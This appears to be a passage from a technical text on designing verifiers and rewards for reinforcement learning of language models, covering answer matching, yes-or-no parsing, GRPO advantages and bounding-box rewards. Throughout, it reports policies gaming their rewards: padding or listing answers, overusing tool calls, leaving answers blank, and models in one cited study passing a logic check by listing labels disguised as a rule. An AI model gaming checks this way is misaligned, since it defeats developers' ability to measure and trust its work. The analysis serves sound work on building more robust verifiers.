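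Policies trained to search for information before answering have exploited looser matching rules. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), which uses a language model in place of a real search engine, early policies wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. The paper attributes this to an exact-match reward, but a strict exact match would score those answers 0, so the rule was presumably closer to a substring match. *ZeroSearch* switched to an F1 reward.

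The policy in *MaskSearch* (2025) found two loopholes in turn. Its reward was recall alone, and the policy learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material. The developers added a penalty that kept answers short, and the policy began listing candidates within the space it had left. They finally replaced word matching with a model's judgement, which scored 34.71 points higher than plain recall and 19.48 points higher than recall with the penalty. (A model also did the evaluation, which probably favoured the policy that had trained on a model's verdicts.)

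Rewarding recall alone causes the same problem outside question answering. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to call chemistry tools and rewarded it for covering the calls in a reference solution, with no penalty for extra calls. The policy made 18.33 calls per question, while the references averaged 3.15, and in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without answering. With rewards based on F1, it made about three calls per question and no longer ran out of budget.

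Repeated words can inflate F1 if the code counts every repeat as an overlap. The formula in *ZeroSearch* is twice the number of overlapping words, divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. With every repeat counted, "Paris Paris Paris" scores 6/4, or 1.5, against "Paris", and more repeats push the score towards 2. Each word of the reference should count at most once. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure in a model that learned to write critiques. The model wrote too many critiques when scored on recall, and eventually repeated the same one when scored with an F1-style measure. The developers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

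### Choosing a rule for training

Exact match may be the only rule that never rewards a list of candidate answers, but it gives the policy little to learn from. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match, substring match and F1 as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that need several searches. F1 gave the best final results, while exact match gave the worst results and shorter responses. Partial credit presumably helped by separating rollouts that would otherwise all have scored 0.

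The choice of matching rule also changes the reported accuracy. The model trained with F1 scored 58.0%, 55.4% and 45.6% on three benchmarks by exact match, but 65.4%, 63.6% and 52.8% by substring match. Verma, who also trained a search agent, says substring match usually inflates accuracy by 5 to 15 points.

Verma's own agent shows that the training reward can be a misleading measure of progress. The reward held at about 0.50 while average exact match on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma blames F1 in one chapter of the book, but the run used a five-part reward that combined F1 with a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and penalties for things like repeated searches, so the fall can't be attributed to F1. Verma's fix multiplies the other four parts by $F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that they count for little when the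 answer is wrong. The multiplier is 0.73 for a perfect answer but 0.44 for "Paris London", so word overlap alone gives more than half the maximum multiplier.

Several projects combine exact match with partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* gives a reward of 1 for an exact match, the F1 score if it is at least 0.3, and otherwise 0. If the reference is one word, a five-word list that includes it still gets partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tests a reward equal to F1 when there is any overlap, and 0.1 when there is none but the format is right. A 20-word answer that includes a one-word reference has an F1 of just under 0.1, so it scores slightly less than a well-formatted answer with no overlap. This reward therefore discourages extreme padding but not short lists.

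Giving a reward of 1 for an exact match and half of F1 for anything else would remove most of the incentive to list several candidate answers. A list of $m$ equally long candidates that share no words then scores $1/(m+1)$ if it includes the right one. The chance that it does is at most $m$ times the chance that the likeliest candidate is right, so on average the list always scores less than the likeliest candidate alone. The argument fails for three or more candidates that share most of their words, such as "World War I II III".

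GRPO weakens this protection on hard questions. If the other seven rollouts all score 0, halving the credit for a list doesn't change the list's advantage, just as giving a numeric closeness score a small weight doesn't change its advantage. Dr. GRPO would keep the resulting update small.

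## Yes-or-no answers

Wording causes less trouble when there are only two possible answers. The verifier converts the policy's answer and the reference to 1 or 0 and checks that they are equal:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b(\hat{y}) \in \{0, 1\} \text{ and } b(\hat{y}) = b(y^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ lowercases its input, trims punctuation, and maps "yes" and "true" to 1, and "no" and "false" to 0. Any other text has no value and scores 0. For the question about the robot and the drawer, "No." and `false` both become 0, so the rollout passes.

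Comparing a yes-or-no answer with the reference answer almost never goes wrong if the code is correct. The main weakness is that a policy that guesses at random passes half the time.

### Parsing errors

Python's `bool` does not work as $b$ because it only tests whether a string is empty, so `bool("False")` is `True`. If the code applies `bool` to both strings, every non-empty answer passes. If the reference is already a Boolean, every non-empty answer passes when the reference is `True` and fails when it is `False`. Either way, if no rollout in a group leaves its answer blank, all of them get the same score and the policy learns nothing. When the reference is the Boolean `False`, only a blank answer passes, because `bool("")` is `False`. A single blank answer in a group of eight then gets an advantage of +2.65, so training teaches the policy to leave answers blank.

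Searching the response for "yes" or "no" causes other errors. "No" occurs inside "know" and "another", and "yes" occurs inside "eyes", so "I don't know" earns full reward whenever the reference is "no". Matching whole words fixes these cases but still finds "false" in "not false", which means the opposite. Reading only the first word misclassifies "No doubt about it" as "no". Code that treats everything except "yes" as "no" accepts "maybe" whenever the reference is "no", which is half the time on a balanced dataset.

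A safer verifier accepts an answer only if the whole extracted text, after normalisation, is one of the listed words. It rejects "Yes, the path is clear", but a prompt that asks for one word makes such answers rare, and the policy can learn to avoid them.

### What guessing does to a group

If the policy guesses blindly on a yes-or-no question, all eight rollouts in a group get the same score with probability $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.8%. In the remaining 99.2% of groups, scores are mixed, so GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses and discourages the rest. If the chance of guessing right is instead 1%, about 92% of groups score all zeros and produce no update.

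Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, estimated how easy it is to guess different kinds of answer in MATH. The last two rows here use their estimates:

| Answer | Chance of guessing right | Groups of eight with mixed scores | Lucky answers per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 50% | 99.2% | 4 |
| One of four options | 25% | 90.0% | 2 |
| A whole number from −10 to 10 | 4.8% | 32% | 0.4 |
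| A simple fraction | 1% | 7.7% | 0.08 |

The damage is smaller than one might expect from the 99.2% figure. If the guesses are unrelated to the reasoning, any given line of reasoning precedes right and wrong answers equally often, so the updates to it roughly cancel over many questions. The remaining noise can still drown out a weak signal from the rollouts that did reason correctly.

To separate the two sources of success, Wang and colleagues write the chance of passing as

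$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$$

where $p_r$ is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the chance of getting it some other way. Suppose the policy reasons its way to the answer 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. On yes-or-no questions it passes 60% of the time, and two-thirds of those passes are guesses. With a 1% chance of guessing right, it passes 20.8% of the time and only about 4% of the passes are guesses.

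Reasoning still scores higher than guessing on yes-or-no questions, since it always scores 1 while guessing averages 0.5. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the average gap in advantage between them is about 1.0, compared with 2.4 on the hard-to-guess question.

Lucky answers may speed up learning at first and hold the policy back later, according to *FAPO* (2025), which studied rollouts with correct answers but flawed reasoning. In its simulation, these rollouts stayed at around 30% of correct rollouts while accuracy rose.

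Some questions with text answers are as easy to guess as yes-or-no questions. For example, a random guess at "Which is larger, A or B?" is right half the time. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tests agents on collections of documents, therefore counts such questions separately from both yes-or-no questions and open ones.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the advantages instead of the questions. Their method, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one $-n_+/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts in the group. These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$, so within a group a lucky correct answer still gets the same advantage as a reasoned one. SignBalance gives less weight than GRPO to groups where few rollouts succeed and more to groups where most do. Blind guessing on yes-or-no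 questions usually splits a group about evenly, so the multiplier is close to 1 and the advantages stay close to GRPO's.

A model with half a billion parameters, trained on MATH with SignBalance, averaged 36.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. The gain on SAT mathematics questions, from 65.6% to 71.9%, probably amounts to only four questions, since all the scores on that benchmark are multiples of 1/64. Accuracy on MATH-500, where answers are open, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

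### When one answer is more common

If 70% of the reference answers are "yes", a policy that always answers "yes" earns an average reward of 0.7, whatever the question is. Answering "yes" at random 70% of the time earns only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so a policy that can't distinguish "yes" questions from "no" questions does best by always giving the more common answer.

GRPO can train a policy to answer "yes" to every question and then leave it stuck there. If "yes" is correct for seven out of ten questions, those seven reinforce "yes" and the other three reinforce "no", so the policy gradually shifts toward "yes". Once it always answers "yes", every group scores either all 1s or all 0s, so every advantage is zero and no update can make the policy answer "no" again.

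Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar result in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read hospital discharge summaries and predict whether the patient would be readmitted, which happened in 22% of cases. After reinforcement learning without class balancing, the model predicted readmission only 6% of the time, and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 0.620 to 0.586. With balancing, macro-F1 rose to 0.652 instead.

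Imbalance doesn't always lead a model to give only the common answer. In the same experiments, a contract-reading task with three classes had an even rarer class, at 11%, and the unbalanced run scored slightly higher than the balanced one (0.857 against 0.851). The model was already good at that task, so always giving the common answer would have greatly reduced its reward, whereas on the hospital task it was not much better than guessing.

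Balancing "yes" and "no" questions in each batch may not be enough, because a group drops out of the update when all its answers get the same score. If the policy has mastered the "yes" questions, most of the remaining groups have the reference answer "no". Zhou and colleagues therefore draw extra questions from each class, discard the groups with equal scores, and fill each class's quota from the rest. A dataset can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within each type of question. If the answer to most questions that start with "Is there" is "yes", the policy can learn to answer "yes" whenever it sees that opening.

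Balancing reduces the reward for a constant answer to 0.5, but blind guessing still earns 0.5 too.

### Removing or rewriting binary questions

The simplest remedy is to leave these questions out. For *Kimi k1.5*, Kimi Team (2025) excluded true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from training. They also had a model guess the answers to the remaining general questions without any reasoning, and dropped a question if any of eight guesses was right. Eight random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a question where each guess has a 1% chance of being right. The filter also removes questions the model can answer from memory, though these are of little use for teaching reasoning. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) uses the same test, with small models making the guesses.

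*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) removed binary questions for the same reason. Its filters matched 5,375 yes-or-no questions and 949 true-or-false questions, together under 1.5% of the roughly 463,000 problems in the dataset at that stage. However, 86% of the yes-or-no questions came from a collection of olympiad problems, which are hard and mostly written by people.

Albalak and colleagues filter out binary questions partly by searching the last line of each question for words such as "is", "does" and "can". As described, this search would also match "What is the area of the triangle?", so the actual code is presumably narrower. They added a language model to catch what the word search missed, and revised its prompt until it found over 98% of the unwanted questions.

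Sarch and colleagues left binary datasets out of Vero but kept multiple-choice questions, where random guessing is still right a quarter of the time if there are four options. Leaving out yes-or-no questions also has a drawback for a model that answers questions about images, because people want to know things like whether something is blocking a robot.

Rewriting questions keeps more of the data than discarding them. Albalak and colleagues turned 47,010 multiple-choice problems into open-ended ones, and *FEVO* (2025), a project on financial reasoning, did the same with its multiple-choice questions. Many yes-or-no questions can also be rewritten. For example, "Is 91 prime?" can become "What is the smallest prime factor of 91?", whose answer is 7. A model could still guess this, since there are few small primes, but guessing would no longer succeed half the time.

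### Paired questions and evidence

Another option is to reward the policy only if it judges both a statement and its negation correctly. A policy that always answers "true" then gets no reward, and two independent guesses are both right with probability 1/4. This helps, but 90% of the groups from a policy that guesses blindly would still contain both passes and failures.

The figure of 1/4 also depends on the guesses being independent. If both statements are in the same prompt, a policy that detects that they contradict each other can label one true and the other false at random, and it passes half the time again. Separate prompts prevent this but require the verifier to combine two rollouts, so a correct answer scores 0 whenever the other is wrong. A policy that is right 80% of the time on each statement would lose credit for a fifth of its correct answers.

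Putting several unrelated questions about the same image in one prompt avoids both problems. Three questions reduce the chance of a lucky pass to 1/8, and seven reduce it to under 1%. (The price is that a response with six of the seven answers right scores the same as one with none right.)

The verifier can also require evidence. If the question is whether one bar on a chart is taller than another, the policy can report both heights, and a program can check them with a numeric tolerance. The evidence should come before the answer. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that models tended to choose true or false before solving the problem, and added an instruction to solve it first.

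For images, Tan and colleagues add a visual grounding score to correct answers, so a lucky "yes" with no support earns about 0.48 instead of 1. That is still much more than the 0 for a wrong answer.

A "no" is harder to support with evidence, because there may be nothing to point at. Suppose a correct "yes" can earn 1 but a correct "no" can earn only about 0.5, because it gets no grounding credit. An unsure policy would then earn more on average by answering "yes" whenever the chance that "yes" is correct is above about one in three. The evidence bonus would therefore bias the policy towards "yes", even on a balanced dataset.

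*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) adds to training responses made with the evidence removed and gives them a negative advantage, which discourages answers that don't depend on what the image shows. With eight ordinary rollouts, that advantage is −1 if four are correct and −0.58 if two or six are.

### Negative marking

Exams often discourage guessing by taking off a mark for each wrong answer. Under GRPO, scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 does nothing by itself. The new reward is $2r - 1$, which doubles both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation:

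$$\frac{(2r_i - 1) - (2\bar{r} - 1)}{2\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for scores of 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues derive the same advantages for scores of −1 and +1.

The penalty for a wrong answer matters if the algorithm doesn't subtract the group's mean reward. In the method that Nie and colleagues tested, for example, a group of eight wrong answers still produces an update. The penalty also matters if the total reward includes other terms, such as a format reward, because widening the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2 halves the format reward's relative weight.

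Negative marking becomes useful when the policy can decline to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, four are wrong and two abstain:

| Reward for right, wrong and abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1, −1, −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
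| 1, −1, 0 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 1, −1, 0.5 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |

The first two schemes treat abstaining as a wrong answer. The third reinforces it in this group, because its reward of 0 is above the group's average. If six rollouts were right, one wrong and one abstained, the third scheme would give abstaining an advantage of −0.90, so the policy would learn to answer.

The last row illustrates a problem that *TIAR* (2026) raises with rewarding abstention more on harder questions. One such reward is $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the policy's success rate on the question. At a success rate of 25%, abstaining earns 0.5. This raises the group's mean reward, so the advantage of a correct answer falls from +1.51 to +1.26 on questions where correct answers are already rare.

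For yes-or-no questions, a penalty of 1 is too small. A blind guess earns $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ on average, the same as abstaining, so the policy has no reason to stop guessing. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, answering beats abstaining when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, answering beats abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above two-thirds. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to three-quarters. If 70% of the references are "yes", always answering "yes" beats abstaining until the penalty exceeds about 2.3.

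### Correct labels without a rule

Checking more yes-or-no values at once makes passing by luck rare, but the policy may find a way to pass that doesn't need luck. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a logic task where this happened. The prompt describes trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

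The verifier runs the model's rule and checks that every train gets the right label, rather than comparing the rule with a stored text, because the same rule can be written in many ways. With ten trains, random labels would pass about once in a thousand attempts. But the correct labels are in the prompt, so a model can pass without stating any pattern by listing them one by one, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound."

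To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues ran each one a second time on the same task with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works because the colours haven't changed, while a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one. On the 250 hardest tasks, a selection of the models gave these results:

| Model | Solved with a rule that survived renaming | Shortcuts out of 250 |
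| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of these tasks. Some answers wrote the list as a rule. For example, GPT-5 defined an eastbound train as one that has any car from a list of individually named cars. Helff and colleagues think this may be a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. It could also be a way to satisfy the prompt's request for a rule, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

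They describe the shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the models without it produced any. But RLVR training didn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 took none, and neither did GPT-5 Mini at low effort. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of the same kind of training as OLMo-3, took 13 across all 1,000 tasks. The training methods of the GPT models are also presumed, because OpenAI hasn't published them in full.

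A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks for about 500 steps, with settings differing only in the verifier. In the copy rewarded by the original check, scores on the original and renamed checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the copy rewarded by the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

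The runs covered one model size and one kind of puzzle, but they differed only in the verifier, so the looser check very probably caused the shortcut. Renaming doesn't prevent every shortcut, though. A policy could still list the eastbound trains by description, such as "has a short red car and two long blue ones", because renaming doesn't change the colours or lengths. Running the rule on trains that weren't in the prompt would catch many of these lists too.

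## One bounding box: overlap with the reference

A predicted bounding box can miss the reference by one pixel or by the width of the image, so most box rewards start from intersection over union (IoU), which scores the overlap between the two boxes from 0 to 1. When a question has several boxes, the verifier pairs each prediction with a reference box, then scores each pair like a single box.

### Computing the overlap

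Describe a box by its left, top, right and bottom edges, $(l, t, r, b)$, measured from the top left corner of the image, and mark the reference with a star. The width and height of the overlap are

$$w_\cap = \max\big(0,\ \min(r, r^*) - \max(l, l^*)\big) \qquad h_\cap = \max\big(0,\ \min(b, b^*) - \max(t, t^*)\big)$$

If $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas of the two boxes, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w_\cap h_\cap}{A + A^* - w_\cap h_\cap}$$

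The denominator subtracts the overlap because adding the two areas counts it twice.

Suppose the reference is a square with sides of 100 pixels, and the prediction is the same size but 10 pixels too far right and 10 too far down. The boxes share 90 × 90 = 8,100 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,100 = 11,900, so the IoU is 0.68. If both squares have sides of 20 pixels, the same offset leaves 100 shared pixels out of 700, and the IoU is 0.14.

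Whether it's fair to score small objects so harshly depends on the source of the error. If a robot has to grasp the object, a box that is off by half the object's width is a bad error at any size. But an annotator's slips are roughly the same number of pixels on small objects as on large ones, so these errors in the reference lower the scores of small objects much more.

Any two boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0, however close they are. For the surveillance camera at [550, 34, 570, 54], a box that starts one pixel past the camera's right edge scores the same as a box at the bottom of the image. If all eight rollouts miss narrowly, the policy learns nothing from the question.

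A policy can also get a nonzero IoU without locating the object. If a bus fills 60% of a photograph, a box around the whole photograph has an IoU of 0.6 and passes the common threshold of 0.5. For the camera, in an image 1,000 pixels square, a box around the whole image has an IoU of only 0.0004. Under GRPO, a rollout with even that small a reward gets the full advantage of +2.65 if the other seven rollouts miss the camera completely.

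Verma views IoU more favourably and argues that it is hard to game, because a policy can't raise its overlap with the true box without locating the object better. That is mostly right once the policy's boxes are near the target. In Verma's own run on RefCOCO, where the model has to find things like "the red cup on the left", average IoU rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 in 44 steps and ended at 0.790. Whole-image boxes couldn't have produced that peak, since few objects fill 88% of a photograph. Such boxes are a risk mainly when the objects are small and the policy can't yet find them.

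### Reading the coordinates

Four numbers can describe a rectangle in several ways, and the numbers alone don't show which format was used. Some datasets store the left and top edges followed by the width and height, which makes the camera's box [550, 34, 20, 20]. A verifier that reads these numbers as corners would put the right edge at 20, to the left of the left edge, and score a correct answer 0. Reading corner coordinates as edges, width and height would instead give a box 570 pixels wide and 54 high, which has an IoU of about 0.01 with the real one.

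The policy can also output reversed corners, where the right edge has a smaller coordinate than the left. Verma points out that such a box has a negative area unless the code replaces negative side lengths with 0. The code must do the same for each side of the overlap separately, because two negative sides multiply to a positive area. If the code leaves out the two max(0, …) in the formulas above, and the policy puts the camera at [590, 74, 610, 94], the box misses the reference by 20 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The "overlap" is (−20) × (−20) = 400, the union is 800 − 400 = 400, and the IoU is 1. With gaps of 25 pixels, the IoU is 3.57. A policy trained on this reward would learn to place boxes diagonally away from the reference. A simple test for this bug is to check that two boxes in opposite corners of an image score 0.

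Many models give coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 rather than in pixels, so that the numbers don't depend on the size of the image. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, convert them with

$$x_{\text{norm}} = \left\lfloor \frac{1000\, x_{\text{pixel}}}{W} \right\rfloor$$

where $W$ is the width of the image and the brackets mean rounding down. Vertical coordinates use the height.

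If the verifier doesn't convert the reference, a correct answer can still get a partial score, which is harder to notice than a string of zeros. On an image 1,200 pixels square, the correct answer for an object that runs from pixel 100 to pixel 300 in both directions is [83, 83, 250, 250]. Its IoU with the unconverted reference is 0.50, which looks like the score of a mediocre box. A graded reward would then slowly teach the policy to answer in pixels. A test on an image 1,000 pixels square wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two scales are the same there.

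Rounding matters on large screenshots. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one unit of the 0 to 1,000 scale is 3.84 pixels. An icon between pixels 1,003 and 1,023 becomes 261 to 266, which converts back to roughly 1,002 to 1,021. Even a perfectly placed box therefore can't score above 0.89 against the original pixels. It is better to convert the reference to the policy's scale, with the same rounding, and compare the boxes there.

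Brackets and quotation marks are less important. In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained models to find buttons and other elements on screens. Their first verifier gave 0 to coordinates written as a Python tuple instead of a JSON list. Replacing it with one that just extracts the numbers, and giving partial credit for the layout tags, raised accuracy only from 79.2% to 79.9%.

### Continuous, fixed and rising thresholds

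The simplest reward is the IoU itself, which a fixed threshold turns into a binary one. V-Triune's reward in *One RL to See Them All* combines the two:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} \text{IoU} & \text{if } \text{IoU} \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.85 for the first 10% of training steps, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. Suppose four rollouts have IoUs of 0.45, 0.60, 0.88 and 0.96. GRPO gives them these advantages:

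| Reward | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IoU itself | −1.32 | −0.59 | +0.76 | +1.15 |
| 1 above 0.5, otherwise 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| V-Triune, $\epsilon = 0.85$ | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.91 | +1.08 |
| V-Triune, $\epsilon = 0.95$ | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| V-Triune, $\epsilon = 0.99$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low threshold stops separating boxes once they all pass, and a high one gives no signal until some box is nearly exact. Ma and colleagues designed the rising threshold to avoid both problems. They tested it by training a 7-billion-parameter model on detection and grounding questions only, and measuring its performance on photographs with several objects:

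| Threshold | Result | Their explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Learned quickly, then got worse | Many coarse boxes earn similar rewards, so predictions drift among them |
| Fixed at 0.99 | More stable, but learned slowly | Almost no early boxes earn anything |
| 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85 | Stopped improving | The last threshold is still too permissive |
| 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Slow start | The first threshold is too strict |
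| 0.85, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Best balance | Early boxes can earn rewards, and later ones have to be precise |

They also tried raising the threshold according to the policy's success rate in each batch, which gave no clear advantage over the fixed schedule.

The explanation for the failure at 0.5 would suit a binary reward better than the paper's own formula. Under the formula, a box with an IoU of 0.8 gets a higher reward than one with 0.6, and GRPO magnifies the difference. Coarse boxes could still get similar rewards for different faults, since a box that is too large and one that is too small can have the same IoU. The comparison shows that a rising threshold works better than a badly chosen fixed one, but it doesn't show that a threshold is necessary, because it leaves out the most obvious alternative, plain IoU with no threshold.

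A threshold of 0.99 is stricter than it sounds. If a box $w$ pixels wide is one pixel too far to the side and otherwise perfect, its IoU is $(w-1)/(w+1)$, so it passes only when

$$w \ge \frac{1+\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

| Threshold | Narrowest box that can be one pixel off |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 pixels |
| 0.85 | 13 pixels |
| 0.95 | 39 pixels |
| 0.99 | 199 pixels |

The camera prediction that was one pixel too far right, with an IoU of 0.90, would earn a reward of 0.90 for the first tenth of V-Triune's training and nothing after that. For the last three-quarters of training, a policy can earn accuracy rewards on small objects only by matching the annotator's box almost to the pixel, including any annotation errors. Such a strict threshold may suit large objects with sharp edges, but a dataset of small objects needs a lower final threshold.

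### Rewards for boxes that miss

Several rewards add a measure of distance, so that a near miss can earn more than a distant one. Generalised IoU uses the smallest box $C$ that encloses both the prediction and the reference. It subtracts the share of $C$ that neither box covers:

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |U|}{|C|}$$

where $|U|$ is the area the two boxes cover together. The score falls towards −1 as the boxes move apart. Complete IoU, a further variant, also takes account of the distance between the centres and the boxes' proportions. (The abbreviation gIoU can be misleading, because in some papers it means the ordinary IoU averaged over a set of test images.)

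Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GRASP*, a method for finding things in satellite and aerial images, give 1 point if the IoU is above 0.5 and add a reward for the distance between the centres. With $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ for the horizontal and vertical distances, and $w^*$ and $h^*$ for the size of the reference box, the added reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{0.5}\right) \qquad d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|\Delta x|}{w^*} + \frac{|\Delta y|}{h^*}\right)$$

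The reward was designed to be smoother than a threshold and fair to objects of different sizes. But two boxes of the same size fail to overlap only when their centres are at least a full width or a full height apart, and then $d$ is at least 0.5 and the reward is 0. The distance term helps to rank boxes that overlap a little, but it can't guide a policy whose boxes are the right size and miss completely. It also ignores the size of the predicted box. If a building fills 60% of an image and sits in the middle, a box covering the whole image gets the full score on both terms.

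A Gaussian reward reaches further. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, train a model to draw a box around an element of a screen, and the system then clicks the centre of that box. One of their two reward terms depends on how far this centre is from the reference's centre:

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

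Here $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are half the width and half the height of the reference, so large elements allow larger errors. The other term, coverage, treats both boxes as bell-shaped clouds and measures how much the clouds overlap. For a reference 20 pixels square and a prediction of the same size, the rewards compare as follows:

| Prediction | IoU | Generalised IoU | GRASP distance | Gaussian point | Gaussian coverage |
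| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 pixels to the right | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 right and 10 down | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 40 to the right | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| 200 to the right | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

For an icon this small, the Gaussian reward 200 pixels away is less than 10⁻¹⁸. The small constant that implementations add to GRPO's denominator would make the difference between two such scores negligible, so the reward would give almost no guidance at that distance, although the paper describes it as giving guidance at any distance. Only generalised IoU still ranks the distant misses in the table.

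However, a click nearer the target isn't always a better one. The closest miss to a "Save" button may be a click on "Delete". If all eight rollouts miss, a distance reward reinforces the nearest ones, even if they all hit the wrong button.

### Clicks on a screen

A model that operates websites and apps usually has to produce a point instead of a box. The reference is still the box around the element, and the verifier checks whether the point $(x, y)$ falls inside it:

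$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l^* \le x \le r^* \text{ and } t^* \le y \le b^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for screen tasks with this reward and a format check. Each element's box already sets the tolerance, so a wide button allows a larger error than a small icon.

Verifiers differ on whether a point on the edge counts. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) accepts it, as the formula above does, while *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses strict inequalities, which exclude it. The difference hardly matters on a large button, but an icon that measures five units each way on the 0 to 1,000 scale has 36 whole-number points if the edges count and only 16 if they don't.

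A point-in-box check gives the same reward to a click in the centre and one on the very edge, and it gives nothing to a click one pixel outside. *UI-AGILE* (2025) replaces it with a reward that falls with distance from the centre, measured as

$$d = \max\left(\frac{|x - c_x|}{w^*/2},\ \frac{|y - c_y|}{h^*/2}\right)$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the reference. This distance is at most 1 inside the box and more than 1 outside it, so a hit is always nearer than a miss. The Gaussian reward doesn't guarantee this, because its contours are ellipses. On a 20-pixel icon, a click 9 pixels right of the centre and 9 below it is inside the box and scores 0.44 on the Gaussian point term. A click 11 pixels to the right misses the box and scores 0.55.

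A graded reward can also separate hits from misses by leaving a gap between their rewards. In one of the comparison runs in *Where Not to Learn* (2026), a click inside the box earns 1, and a valid click outside it earns between about 0.4 and −0.2, depending on the distance.

Kang and colleagues compared four rewards on ScreenSpot, a benchmark where the model has to find elements on phone, desktop and web screens. They trained each version for 500 steps:

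| The model's answer | Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 1 if IoU is above 0.5 | 79.9% |
| Box | IoU itself | 81.6% |
| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the centre | 82.7% |
| Point | 1 if inside the reference box | 83.4% |

They conclude that the reward should match the purpose of the task, which here is to click on the element. That is sensible advice, and training on the benchmark's own scoring rule is unlikely to do badly. The 80-pixel rule doesn't match this purpose, because it accepts clicks well outside a small icon and rejects clicks near the ends of a long button.

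The ranking is less certain. The point rewards also changed what the model had to write, so the verifier may explain little of the gap between boxes and points. The best and worst results differ by 3.5 points of accuracy, which is as much as accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues later increased the number of rollouts per group from six to eight.

*GUI-G²* reports a much larger effect on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the benchmark:

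| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 if IoU is above 0.5 | 85.8% |
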